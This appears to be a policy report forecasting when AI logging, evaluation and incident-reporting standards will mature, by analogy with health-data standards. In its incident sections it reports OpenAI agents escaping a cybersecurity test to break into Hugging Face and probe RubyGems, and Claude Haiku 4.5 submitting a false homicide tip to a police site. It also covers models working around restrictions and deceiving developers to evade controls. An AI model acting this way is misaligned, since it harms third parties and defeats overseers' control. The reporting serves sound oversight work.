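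Mandatory reporting has a similar gap. A company has to report a side effect only after learning of it, which often depends on a doctor mentioning it. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Data can therefore be very incomplete even when there is a legal duty to report and a good format for doing so. Clear definitions should help, since hospital staff often misjudged what to report, but somebody also has to notice the event.

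### Who must report AI incidents, and how fast

In July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. The EU has separate reporting channels for high-risk systems, under Article 73 of the AI Act, and for the most capable general-purpose models, under Article 55. Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice explains the Article 55 channel in detail.

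| | Article 73 | Commitment 9 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of the most capable models that signed the code | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| To whom | Usually a national authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
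| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | |
| Applies from | August 2026, with the qualification below | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

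FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* calls New York's rule more demanding than Europe's, which is true for most incidents. However, the EU allows only two days to report an incident in which AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Under Article 73, the period starts once a provider knows of a possible serious incident and has established that its system caused or probably caused it, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A drug company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected event, even if it doubts that its medicine was responsible. An AI company with a complicated failure could spend weeks deciding whether its model was involved before the European deadline period began.

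Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has deferred the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026). The rules defining high-risk systems are in the same chapter as the deferred requirements, so it is unclear how much Article 73 covers before then. Once it applies fully, a company that fails to report could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

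The laws differ more in what counts as an incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined. For example, if an AI system cut off a city's electricity for two days, the company could argue that the disruption was reversible because the power came back.

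California's list of "critical safety incidents" is narrower. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines that risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

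The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows the effect of these definitions. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the platform. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The paper uses the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. Nobody was injured, so in California only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. The European code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and allows five days to report them. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the attack reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

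### The search for a common form

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria in eight groups, covering matters such as the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI model. Only seven are mandatory, so a journalist or an injured user can write a basic report without knowing which model a company used. The framework is voluntary, and governments can adapt it.

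It also separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly have occurred. The Common Formats similarly distinguish incidents from near misses. Most of the legal duties cover only incidents, although near misses are usually more common and companies have less to fear from admitting them.

The EU has been designing its own incident-report forms. The Commission consulted on draft guidance and a template for Article 73 from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate Commission template for general-purpose models and stresses that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. One company could need both templates. If its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, the right form might depend on whether the company attributed the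 failure to the model or to the product built on it.

Neither the drug format nor the early AI proposals were designed for AI agents. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft Article 73 guidance for assuming that an incident involves one system failing once, with one clear cause. The Hugging Face attack did not fit that pattern. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 700 agents had taken part. A regulator could count the attack as one incident, because there was one victim and one test, or as hundreds, because each agent misbehaved. If two companies counted differently, their totals would not be comparable.

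Pustozerova and colleagues collected suggestions from 23 experts on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They propose that the report describe each step that led to the harm, including the messages exchanged, the tools used and the agent's level of autonomy. It would also list what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, because an attacker could plant an instruction there in March that takes effect in December. By then the March log might be gone, because the AI Act requires companies to keep logs for only six months.

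Pustozerova and colleagues' proposal covers attacks on agents, for which they find no reporting standard exists. An earlier framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) covers incidents without an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues think their own description of the agent could also be used for such incidents, and they mention the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins as examples.

Some of the experts warned that such detailed reports would be dangerous. A full record of how an agent failed could contain customers' data or teach others how to repeat the attack, and the database of reports would attract attackers. The proposal also does not specify the purpose of reporting. An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the exact software and settings, while a court needs evidence that nobody has altered. A form that served both would be long, and companies would be slow to complete it.

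### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open cases. The model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might know something about a murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

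No law appears to have required anyone to report this failure. That makes it a good test of a reporting form, because small failures will be much more common than attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The table applies the main parts of a drug report to this failure.

| Part of a drug report | The police tip | Agreed definition for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Anthropic, and separately the police | Mostly, but no shared case number to link two reports |
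| Patient | Nobody clearly harmed. Possibly the police or the victim's family | No |
| Product | Claude Haiku 4.5, with test software that gave it access to the web | No |
| Event | A false statement on an official form | No shared dictionary |
| Seriousness | Marked as spam, no known harm | Differs by law |
| Cause | The model, the task or the access to live websites | No shared method |

The product is harder to define in an AI incident report than in a drug report. A drug report identifies a pill by its name, dose and batch, but "Claude Haiku 4.5" corresponds only to the name. The same model could not have sent the tip without a tool for using web pages, and it might not have tried if its instructions had been different. If a report named only the model, a regulator might blame the model for a fault in the test.

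The event has no standard name either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. OpenAI calls unexpected actions by its models "misalignment", a much broader term. Someone searching both companies' disclosures for false statements to public authorities could not find them by label and would have to read every case.

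People could also disagree about how serious an incident is. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of the cases it had found minimal. The police pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families and said companies must keep their systems from sending false information. Both views are reasonable, because Anthropic was describing the harm that occurred, while the police were concerned with the harm that could have occurred. The model would have behaved the same way if the spam filter had let the tip through and detectives had spent a week on it. A useful form would therefore have separate fields for actual and potential harm.

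Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explains a model evading a paywall better than it explains the police tip. The model had instructions to invent tasks on random pages and perform them, so the design of the test probably contributed to the tip at least as much as persistence did. A drug report could record both explanations and who held them.

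CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, at least 62 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew, and it told the police at most 19 days after finding out.

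Reporting deadlines would therefore have made little difference. A 15-day limit counted from discovery would have brought the notification forward by at most four days, and New York's 72-hour limit by at most 16. Anthropic evidently had the records, since it could later establish the date, the model and the task. The larger problem was that nobody had spotted the tip in them. European drug companies must search the medical literature for side effects at least once a week. An equivalent duty to review what agents have done on outside websites would have helped more in this case than a better reporting form.

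Drug rules also require American companies to report non-serious cases periodically, with a summary, so that a regulator can notice if a minor problem becomes frequent. Anthropic, by contrast, published its October report voluntarily, and another company with the same kind of incident could have chosen not to report it.

### What the Commission had to ask

Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes European Commission officials as saying that both companies told them about the two big break-ins before the public knew.

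OpenAI filed a formal report on the Hugging Face attack but not on two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent researchers said, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly, and notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to qualify.

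The Commission has since relied on requesting information from developers. It first used its new powers to demand information in August 2026, when it questioned leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

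In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The first of these questions is the most revealing, because a drug regulator can count the serious cases a company has reported by searching its own database, whereas the Commission had to ask more than a year after the duty to report began. The Commission may have asked partly to check the companies' accounts, but without a clear threshold for a serious incident, even a complete set of formal reports would not have answered the question.

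The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both break-ins happened during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If it does not, a common reporting form would not help with some of the most informative incidents, because companies would have no duty to fill it in.

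### Free text now, or a common form first

California has chosen the quickest approach, a reporting form that requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Such a form takes little time to design, and companies can use it to describe failures that nobody foresaw. A regulator can follow up on a report that 700 agents attacked another company even if there is no code for that kind of event.

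The objection is that nobody can reliably add up such reports. Drug regulators look for side effects that appear unusually often among the reports on one medicine, and an AI regulator could do the same with models. Suppose 10 of 50 reports about one model describe an agent exceeding its permissions, compared with 18 of 450 reports about other models. The shares are 20% and 4%, so the problem appears five times as often in reports about the first model. If the company behind that model files half of its 10 cases under "tool errors", a search by category finds only five, and the ratio falls to 2.5.

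With 500 reports, the regulator can work around the free text by reading them all. At ten minutes each, that takes about 83 hours, or two weeks for one person, and a language model could do a first pass in minutes. Reading two million drug reports at the same rate would take more than 330,000 hours. Free text is therefore a much smaller handicap for AI regulators today than it would be for the FDA, at least until the number of reports grows.

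Reading a report can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. If the report leaves out the model version or the agent's permissions, the company may no longer have that information a year later. A victim and a developer may also describe the same event so differently that it looks like two. And even a perfect form, like free text, can't show how often a failure happens per task unless companies also disclose how much people use each model.

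It would be better to require AI incident reports immediately, in free text with a few fixed fields, than to wait for a complete standard. FDA's first three versions of E2B came out within little more than four years, so its early designers did not get it right at once, and by the time R3 was ready the cost of switching had become a large part of the delay. A long AI form written now would probably need replacing once agents work differently. The fixed fields should be a shared case number, the dates of the event and of its discovery, the exact model version, the tools and permissions the model had, and the actual and potential harm. Regulators in the EU, California and New York could agree on those without first agreeing on which incidents are serious.

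## What the cases share, and the forecast they support

Health data standards usually had a usable first version within a few years and then took a decade or more to become routine. Adjusting that record for the main differences between health data and AI gives central estimates for routine use of 2036 for logging, 2038 for incident reporting and 2041 for evaluation. For any of the three, a date five years earlier or ten years later would not be surprising.

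### Ten cases on one clock

The table gives the years from the start of work to each milestone. A plus sign means "at least this long", either because the case had not reached the milestone by the end of the evidence or because work began before the first known date.

| Case | Start | First publication | Binding in the US | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL7 version 2 | 1987 | 0.6 | No | 10 |
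| HL7 version 3 | 1994 | 7 | No | 17+ |
| FHIR | 2011 | 2.4 | 11.3 | 12 |
| DICOM | 1983 | 2 | No | 20 |
| Electronic claims | 1996 | 4 | 7.2 | 7+ |
| ICD-10 codes | Before 1990 | Unknown | 25+ | 25+ |
| Claims attachments | 1996 | 9 | 30+ | 30+ |
| Audit logs | 1998 | 3 | 6.7 | 14 |
| Drug reports, E2B(R3) | 2003 | 9 | 23 | 23+ |
| Common Formats for patient safety | 2005 | 4 | No | 14+ |

Many of these entries depend on which start and end dates are chosen. The counts for claims, attachments and the Common Formats start with the law that called for each, although some of the technical work was older. Medblocks' *A History of HL7* dates X12, the family of business formats behind the electronic claims, to 1979, and starting there would add 17 years to the count for claims. The nine years for attachments end with the specifications that HHS proposed in 2005 and later dropped. FHIR's dates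 are also disputed, since NIH's *History of FHIR* puts the first official release in late 2014, months after the trial version counted here.

FHIR's 12 years to routine use is the midpoint of a range of 11 to 13 years. ONC reported that in 2022 one in six hospitals did not use a FHIR interface to give patients' apps access to data, which suggests that most of the others did. *Patient Engagement Capabilities Among Hospitals* (2025), from ASTP, the office formerly called ONC, reports that by 2024, 81% of hospitals let patients get their records through apps that connect by a documented interface. Both figures count hospitals that offer access, whether or not patients use it. DICOM's 20 years is also a midpoint, of a range of 17 to 23 years.

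The median time to first publication is four years, with a range from seven months to nine years. For the six cases that have a binding date, the median time to that date is about 17 years. That number means little, because it falls between FHIR's 11 years and the drug reports' 23, and no case is close to it.

Routine use is the hardest to summarise because only four of the ten cases have a full duration. Those four took 10, 12, 14 and 20 years, with a median of 13. Including the other six at their minimum lengths raises the median to about 16, and the true figure can only be higher. When some patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers use a method that counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed. Applied here, that method gives a median of 20 years.

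Ten cases are too few for a precise forecast. If the nine known times to first publication were a random sample of all such standards, we could be 96% confident only that the median for the whole group was between two and nine years. But the sample isn't random, and the cases aren't independent, since HL7 wrote three of the standards and HIPAA prompted at least three others.

### From a registration date to a forecast

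ISO/IEC registered its AI logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, on 15 March 2024. FHIR took 11 years, 3 months and 20 days from its acceptance as a project on 11 September 2011 to its federal deadline on 31 December 2022. If the logging standard took equally long:

15 March 2024 + 11 years, 3 months and 20 days = 5 July 2035

Counting instead from FHIR's oldest archived draft, dated May 2012, shortens the interval to about 10 years and 7 months and moves the forecast to October 2034. HHS's audit log rule was faster, taking 6 years and 8 months from proposal to compliance date, which would put the forecast at November 2030. The drug report format took about 23 years in the United States, which would put the forecast at 2047.

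All three dates are probably wrong as forecasts of when requirements will become binding. The EU's logging duty for high-risk systems begins on 2 December 2027, less than four years after ISO/IEC 24970 was registered. Legislators chose that date, so an average of health standards could not have predicted it. The three dates are more useful as a guide to when a regulator might require one particular log format, which neither the AI Act nor the draft standards do.

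### Predicting the health cases from each other

We can test how far to trust this method by forecasting each health case from the median of the others and comparing the forecast with what happened. For routine use, the forecasts are based only on the four finished cases, as they would be if a forecaster looked only at successful standards. The table shows the errors in years, rounded. A plus means the forecast was too long.

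| Case | First publication | Binding date | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HL7 version 2 | +3.5 | | +4 |
| HL7 version 3 | −3.5 | | −4 or worse |
| FHIR | +1.5 | +12 | +2 |
| DICOM | +2 | | −8 |
| Electronic claims | −0.5 | +16 | Can't tell |
| ICD-10 codes | | −14 or worse | −12 or worse |
| Claims attachments | −5.5 | −19 or worse | −17 or worse |
| Audit logs | +1 | +16 | −2 |
| Drug reports, E2B(R3) | −5.5 | −12 | −10 or worse |
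| Common Formats | −0.5 | | −1 or worse |

The method works tolerably well for first publication, where the typical error is two years. It fails for binding dates, where every error exceeds 11 years. Some legislators set early dates and mostly kept to them, while others let decades pass, so the median describes neither group. A forecaster should take binding dates from the laws and add some time for postponements.

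For routine use, the forecast was off by two to eight years in the finished cases. It was too short for five of the six unfinished cases, and there is too little evidence to judge the sixth. The forecast is biased toward short times because it is based only on standards that succeeded.

A better starting point for AI is therefore 16 years rather than 13. The full 20 would probably be too pessimistic, because two of the longest cases, ICD-10 and the drug reports, replaced older versions that still worked, so nobody was in a hurry to switch. AI has few established standards of this kind to replace, so companies and regulators have more to gain from the first usable one.

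### How long other committees take

Research on internet standards offers a check on the drafting times. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) studied proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Proposals that became standards took 774 days on average, a little over two years, and the average rose by 49 days a year.

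Simcoe suspected that commercial interests were slowing the committees down, and tested this by comparing standards with documents that the IETF publishes only for information. Both go through the same process, often in the same committee, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Each additional percentage point of participants from private companies added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the informational documents. Their share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, so commercial interests added nearly eight months to a typical standard.

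Later standards took even longer. In *RFC Evaluation 2018*, Huitema (2021) found that a random sample of IETF documents approved in 2018 took an average of 3 years and 4 months, including 2 years and 10 months in the working group. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Huitema measures from an author's first individual draft and Simcoe from the first draft submitted to a committee.

AI standards have so far had similar timelines. EN 18286, the European quality management standard, took 38 months from the Commission's request to adoption, and Lagonsin (2026) reported later that month, in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, that the British edition was out. Two older ISO/IEC documents on AI were due on 19 August 2023. The one on managing an AI system from design to retirement came out four months late (iTeh Standards, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence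 — AI system life cycle processes*, 2023), and the one on AI applications came out five months late (iTeh Standards, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for AI applications*, 2024).

Two to five years is therefore a reasonable expectation for a first publication, if the project lasts that long. About 40% of the internet proposals in Simcoe's data were not published during the study period. The ten health cases include version 3, which mostly failed in the United States, but they leave out any project that was abandoned before anyone wrote its history.

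### FHIR or the billing codes

The forecast changes by several years depending on which health data standard is treated as the closest match to AI standards. FHIR resembles them in its technology and market. A few large developers supplied most users, the standard was new and didn't replace an earlier edition, and people could adopt it one connection at a time. The billing standards resemble AI standards in their politics, because the law came first and the standards were late.

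ICD-10 took 6 years and 8 months to go from the American rule to nationwide use. The same interval, counted from the AI Act's publication in July 2024, would end in March 2031, more than four years before the date estimated from FHIR.

FHIR is a better guide than the ICD-10 billing codes to how use of a standard grows, though the codes better show how deadlines slip. ICD-10 came into use in a day because hospitals could not get paid without it, whereas a company that keeps poor AI logs still gets paid by its customers. Authorities could change this by refusing to let a system be sold without adequate logs, but the AI Act leaves the first check of compliance to most providers of high-risk systems themselves. March 2031 is therefore a sensible early date for routine use of a logging standard, and the central estimate should be later.

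The cases are also mostly American, so they may overstate how long other countries will take. Japan and the EU required the current drug report format years before the United States did. But the EU's first deadlines for AI standards slipped, much as the American billing deadlines did.

### Reasons to expect faster adoption

AI has few leading developers. In health care, the concentration of users among a few developers made the last stage before a deadline very quick. The few developers that had the required FHIR interface by August 2022 already served most users, and by the end of December more than 95% of certified developers had met the deadline, according to EHRIntelligence's *95% of Certified Health IT Developers Met ONC Cures Act Deadline*.

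AI companies can also move quickly when a format helps them. In April 2025, Google released A2A, a protocol that lets AI agents from different companies communicate. Some 150 organisations had adopted it by that autumn, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). But no standards body had examined it first, and experts soon pointed out security and privacy problems.

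Concentration helps less once a standard has to reach the developers' customers. *A national survey of digital health company experiences* asked 141 companies how their products connect to hospital record systems. It found that 73% had used standard interfaces in live products, but 68% had used a record supplier's proprietary interface. Most companies used both, so the standard interfaces had not replaced the proprietary ones.

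Smaller organisations also adopt standards more slowly. Between 2008 and 2024, the share of hospitals with certified record software rose from 9% to 99%, while the share of physicians rose from 17% to 91% (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements*, 2026). Evaluation and incident reporting for the most capable models involve only a handful of companies, but logging for high-risk systems involves every firm that sells hiring software, so market concentration should speed the adoption of logging standards less.

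The second advantage is that laws on AI testing, logging and incidents already exist, whereas FHIR had no federal deadline for almost nine years after its first publication. This advantage is easy to overrate, because officials can delay the deadlines. ONC postponed its FHIR deadlines only six months after publishing them, as the Federal Register's *Information Blocking and the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2020) records.

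AI may speed up work on standards. *Embracing AI as a Force Multiplier for Health Data Standards* (Vreeman, 2026) says that developers can now ask an AI assistant to write a FHIR query and get a useful answer. HL7 has also begun to publish its specifications, including drafts open for comment, in a form that language models can read more easily. A small company that once needed a specialist to interpret a standard may soon be able to use an AI assistant instead, with someone checking the output.

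This works for FHIR because the text is free, in the public domain and already in models' training data. Vreeman notes that some standards bodies restrict or forbid the use of their texts in AI. CEN and CENELEC sell theirs, so an assistant may have been trained on much less material about a European logging standard than about FHIR. Faster drafting also doesn't shorten the six months of consultation and voting, and the experts would still have to agree.

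### Reasons to expect slower adoption

AI changes faster than the things health standards describe, so an AI standard can be out of date by the time it is finished. Simcoe's data suggest that rapid change also makes agreement harder. Commercial conflict delayed internet standards more where the technology was changing faster, probably because companies there had more to lose if the committee chose a competitor's design.

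For evaluation, the lack of an agreed measure of success may matter even more. Watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content that software can later recognise, has the same problem. Under EU and California laws, these marks should survive tampering as far as is technically feasible, but *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) finds that no law, standard or code yet specifies how much editing a mark must survive.

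They ran a small test of four systems, with five outputs each. For text and audio, the detectors recognised 9 of 10 original outputs but only 1 of 20 after ordinary changes such as paraphrasing a text or speeding up a recording. For images and video, they recognised all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered versions. Twenty outputs are too few to establish how reliable the systems are, but the results show why "robust" needs a numerical threshold. Without one, a company could call any of the four systems robust, and a regulator would have nothing to measure that claim against.

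Nanotechnology had a similar difficulty. The European Commission recommended a definition of nanomaterials in 2011, before standard methods for measuring them existed. A separate research project then had to develop those methods at considerable cost, as Faveri and colleagues describe. AI evaluation is in the same position now. The problem is milder for incident reporting, because regulators can collect free-text descriptions in the meantime.

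Secrecy adds to the delay. AI companies have reasons to hide how they test for dangerous abilities, whereas hospitals had no reason to hide how they recorded a blood glucose result. Some of the companies' reasons are good, since a published test can teach people to pass it or to do the dangerous thing. Similarly, Nemecek and colleagues point out that anyone with an open watermark detector can keep editing a text until the detector no longer detects the watermark.

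Finally, governments compete over AI in a way they never did over medical billing. The international telegraph rules of 1865 rested on mutual trust and worked for decades, but in the First World War Britain cut Germany's undersea cables. Faveri and colleagues conclude that AI standards need ways to check compliance that still work when governments distrust each other. That is sound advice, though governments take longer to agree on such checks than on a file format. From a shared test for whether a model can help design a weapon, each government would also learn something about what the others' models can do.

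### Putting numbers on the differences

In the table, the estimate for each kind of standard starts at 16 years from the start of work to routine use, with years added or subtracted for each difference.

| Difference from the health cases | Evaluation | Logging | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Few leading developers | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Laws already in force | −1 | −2 | −2 |
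| Help from AI | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fast-changing technology | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| No agreed measure of success | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Secrecy | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rivalry between states | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Adjusted estimate | 16 | 12 | 13 |

Two of these adjustments have some basis in the cases. FHIR, with its few large suppliers, took about four years less than the starting estimate, and audit logs, which the law required early, took two years less. Evaluation gets only half of the legal adjustment because the AI Act's duty to evaluate specifies so little. The other numbers are judgements, and a reasonable person could change most of them by a year or two. Someone who gave secrecy and rivalry no weight would expect routine evaluation standards two years sooner.

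The forecast puts mature logging standards in 2036, 12 years after the registration of ISO/IEC 24970 in March 2024. It puts mature evaluation standards in 2041, 16 years after ISO/IEC began its specification on red teaming in April 2025, and mature incident-reporting standards in 2038, 13 years after the OECD published its common framework in February 2025.

### The forecast

These dates are this report's estimates. Each range in brackets should contain the real date about three times in four. If it doesn't, the date will probably come later than the range, or never come because people abandon the standard, as American hospitals largely did with HL7 version 3.

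| | First publication | Binding date | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2029 (2028–2031) | General duty since August 2025. A specific standard behind it: 2032 (2030–2042) | 2041 (2034–2055) |
| Logging | Early 2027 (December 2026 to September 2027) | December 2027 (to December 2029) | 2036 (2031–2048) |
| Incident reporting | Common form: 2029 (2027–2034) | Duties to report since August 2025. A common form in two major jurisdictions: 2033 (2029–2045) | 2038 (2032–2050) |

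For evaluation, the first column refers to the red-teaming specification. General guidance on AI testing is already out, but it does little to make results comparable. The binding date assumes that the Commission asks for standards on general-purpose models within about two years. If it keeps relying on its code of practice instead, the date could move into the 2040s.

The logging dates are the firmest because the international text is nearly finished. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24970* records that the main vote on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, and iTeh Standards gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition. That edition could easily slip to the autumn, given how late the two older ISO/IEC documents were. The logging duty has a fixed date, and the forecast range allows up to two years for another postponement or lenient enforcement, roughly as happened with the American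 billing deadlines.

Logging standards count as being in routine use once an investigator can compare two companies' logs without weeks of explanation. That is forecast for 2036, though most companies may well have logging switched on by 2030. There is no evidence that hospitals' audit logs can be compared this easily yet.

The range for incident reporting is wide because two very different outcomes are plausible. The EU, California and New York could agree on a short form within a few years, since they expect few reports and a handful of companies would file most of them. Or each could build its own database first and then face the same kind of replacement costs that delayed the drug report format. The first outcome is somewhat more likely while the databases are still small.

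### A five-year plan by comparison

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* gives a much faster timetable. The paper comes from CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports international cooperation on AI, and draws on four case studies from outside health care. Its roadmap for governments has four overlapping phases.

| Months | Main task for governments |
|---|---|
| 1–18 | Agree on definitions and methods of measurement |
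| 12–36 | Write adaptable rules and test them in pilot projects |
| 24–48 | Set up audits and recognise each other's certificates |
| 36–60 | Extend successful pilots across borders and create permanent bodies |

If governments had begun when the report came out in November 2025, they would finish in November 2030, before the earliest date in any of the three ranges for routine use. The timeline is a recommendation rather than a prediction, because Faveri and colleagues did not base the length of each phase on how long similar steps took in the four cases.

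The roadmap is still useful as a best case. The European Commission gave its standards bodies 23 months for AI standards, and the quickest standard took 38. If each phase of the roadmap overran by the same proportion, the 60 months would become about 99, and the work would end in early 2034. That date is within the ranges for logging and incident reporting and at the very start of the range for evaluation. The overlap is mildly reassuring, but applying one standard's delay to one plan hardly provides independent confirmation.

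### Set against forecasts of AI progress

Whether these dates are late depends on how fast AI develops, and forecasts made in 2026 disagree by more than twenty years. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI aimed for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The red-teaming specification would come out a month later if it took the usual 36 months. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports a similarly early forecast by Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a basic form of artificial general intelligence.

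A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 expected a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when the panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong prediction records.

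These forecasts are about different achievements, so the forecasters disagree less than the gap between their dates suggests. A company could automate much of its research years before AI outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant. OpenAI's date is also a company target, and it deserves the same caution as a standards committee's timetable.

If the early dates for automated AI research are right, the logging standard would probably be published before it arrives, but none of the three kinds of standard would be in routine use. Regulators would have to oversee the research with general duties, free-text reports and tests that differ from company to company. If the panel's dates are right, all three kinds would probably be in routine use 6 to 14 years before automated AI research arrives, though the late end of every range extends beyond 2047.

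Very capable AI could also help the standards mature sooner. Agents might convert one company's logs into another's format, or rerun a test under ten different conditions overnight, so people would need less prior agreement on log formats and test conditions. This is the best reason to take the early ends of the ranges seriously. But in the health cases, most of the wait came after a usable text existed, while hospitals budgeted, lawmakers postponed and suppliers looked after their existing customers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. To the extent that they are right, more capable AI would shorten the drafting of standards much more than their adoption.

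## What governance can rely on in the meantime

Until AI standards are in routine use, governments will have to rely mainly on duties that companies can meet without a common format, and on people who can look inside those companies. Several such arrangements already cover the few developers of the most capable models, but far fewer cover the thousands of companies that build or use products based on those models.

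### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a trial-use standard. Independent experts wrote it in about nine months, and it came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties it supports began. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, all providers of general-purpose models can use the chapters on transparency and copyright. The chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

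Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing does not give a company the presumption of conformity, but it makes the regulator more predictable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says officials will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses that advantage and must show compliance with the matching duties in another way.

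By September 2026 the list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list, although the Act's duties apply to models they offer in the EU.

Like an early version of FHIR, the code leaves much for its users to work out. Commitment 8 requires companies to divide up four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Published more than 15 months after the code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this requirement using its wording, related law and practice in other dangerous industries, and turns the interpretation into a checklist.

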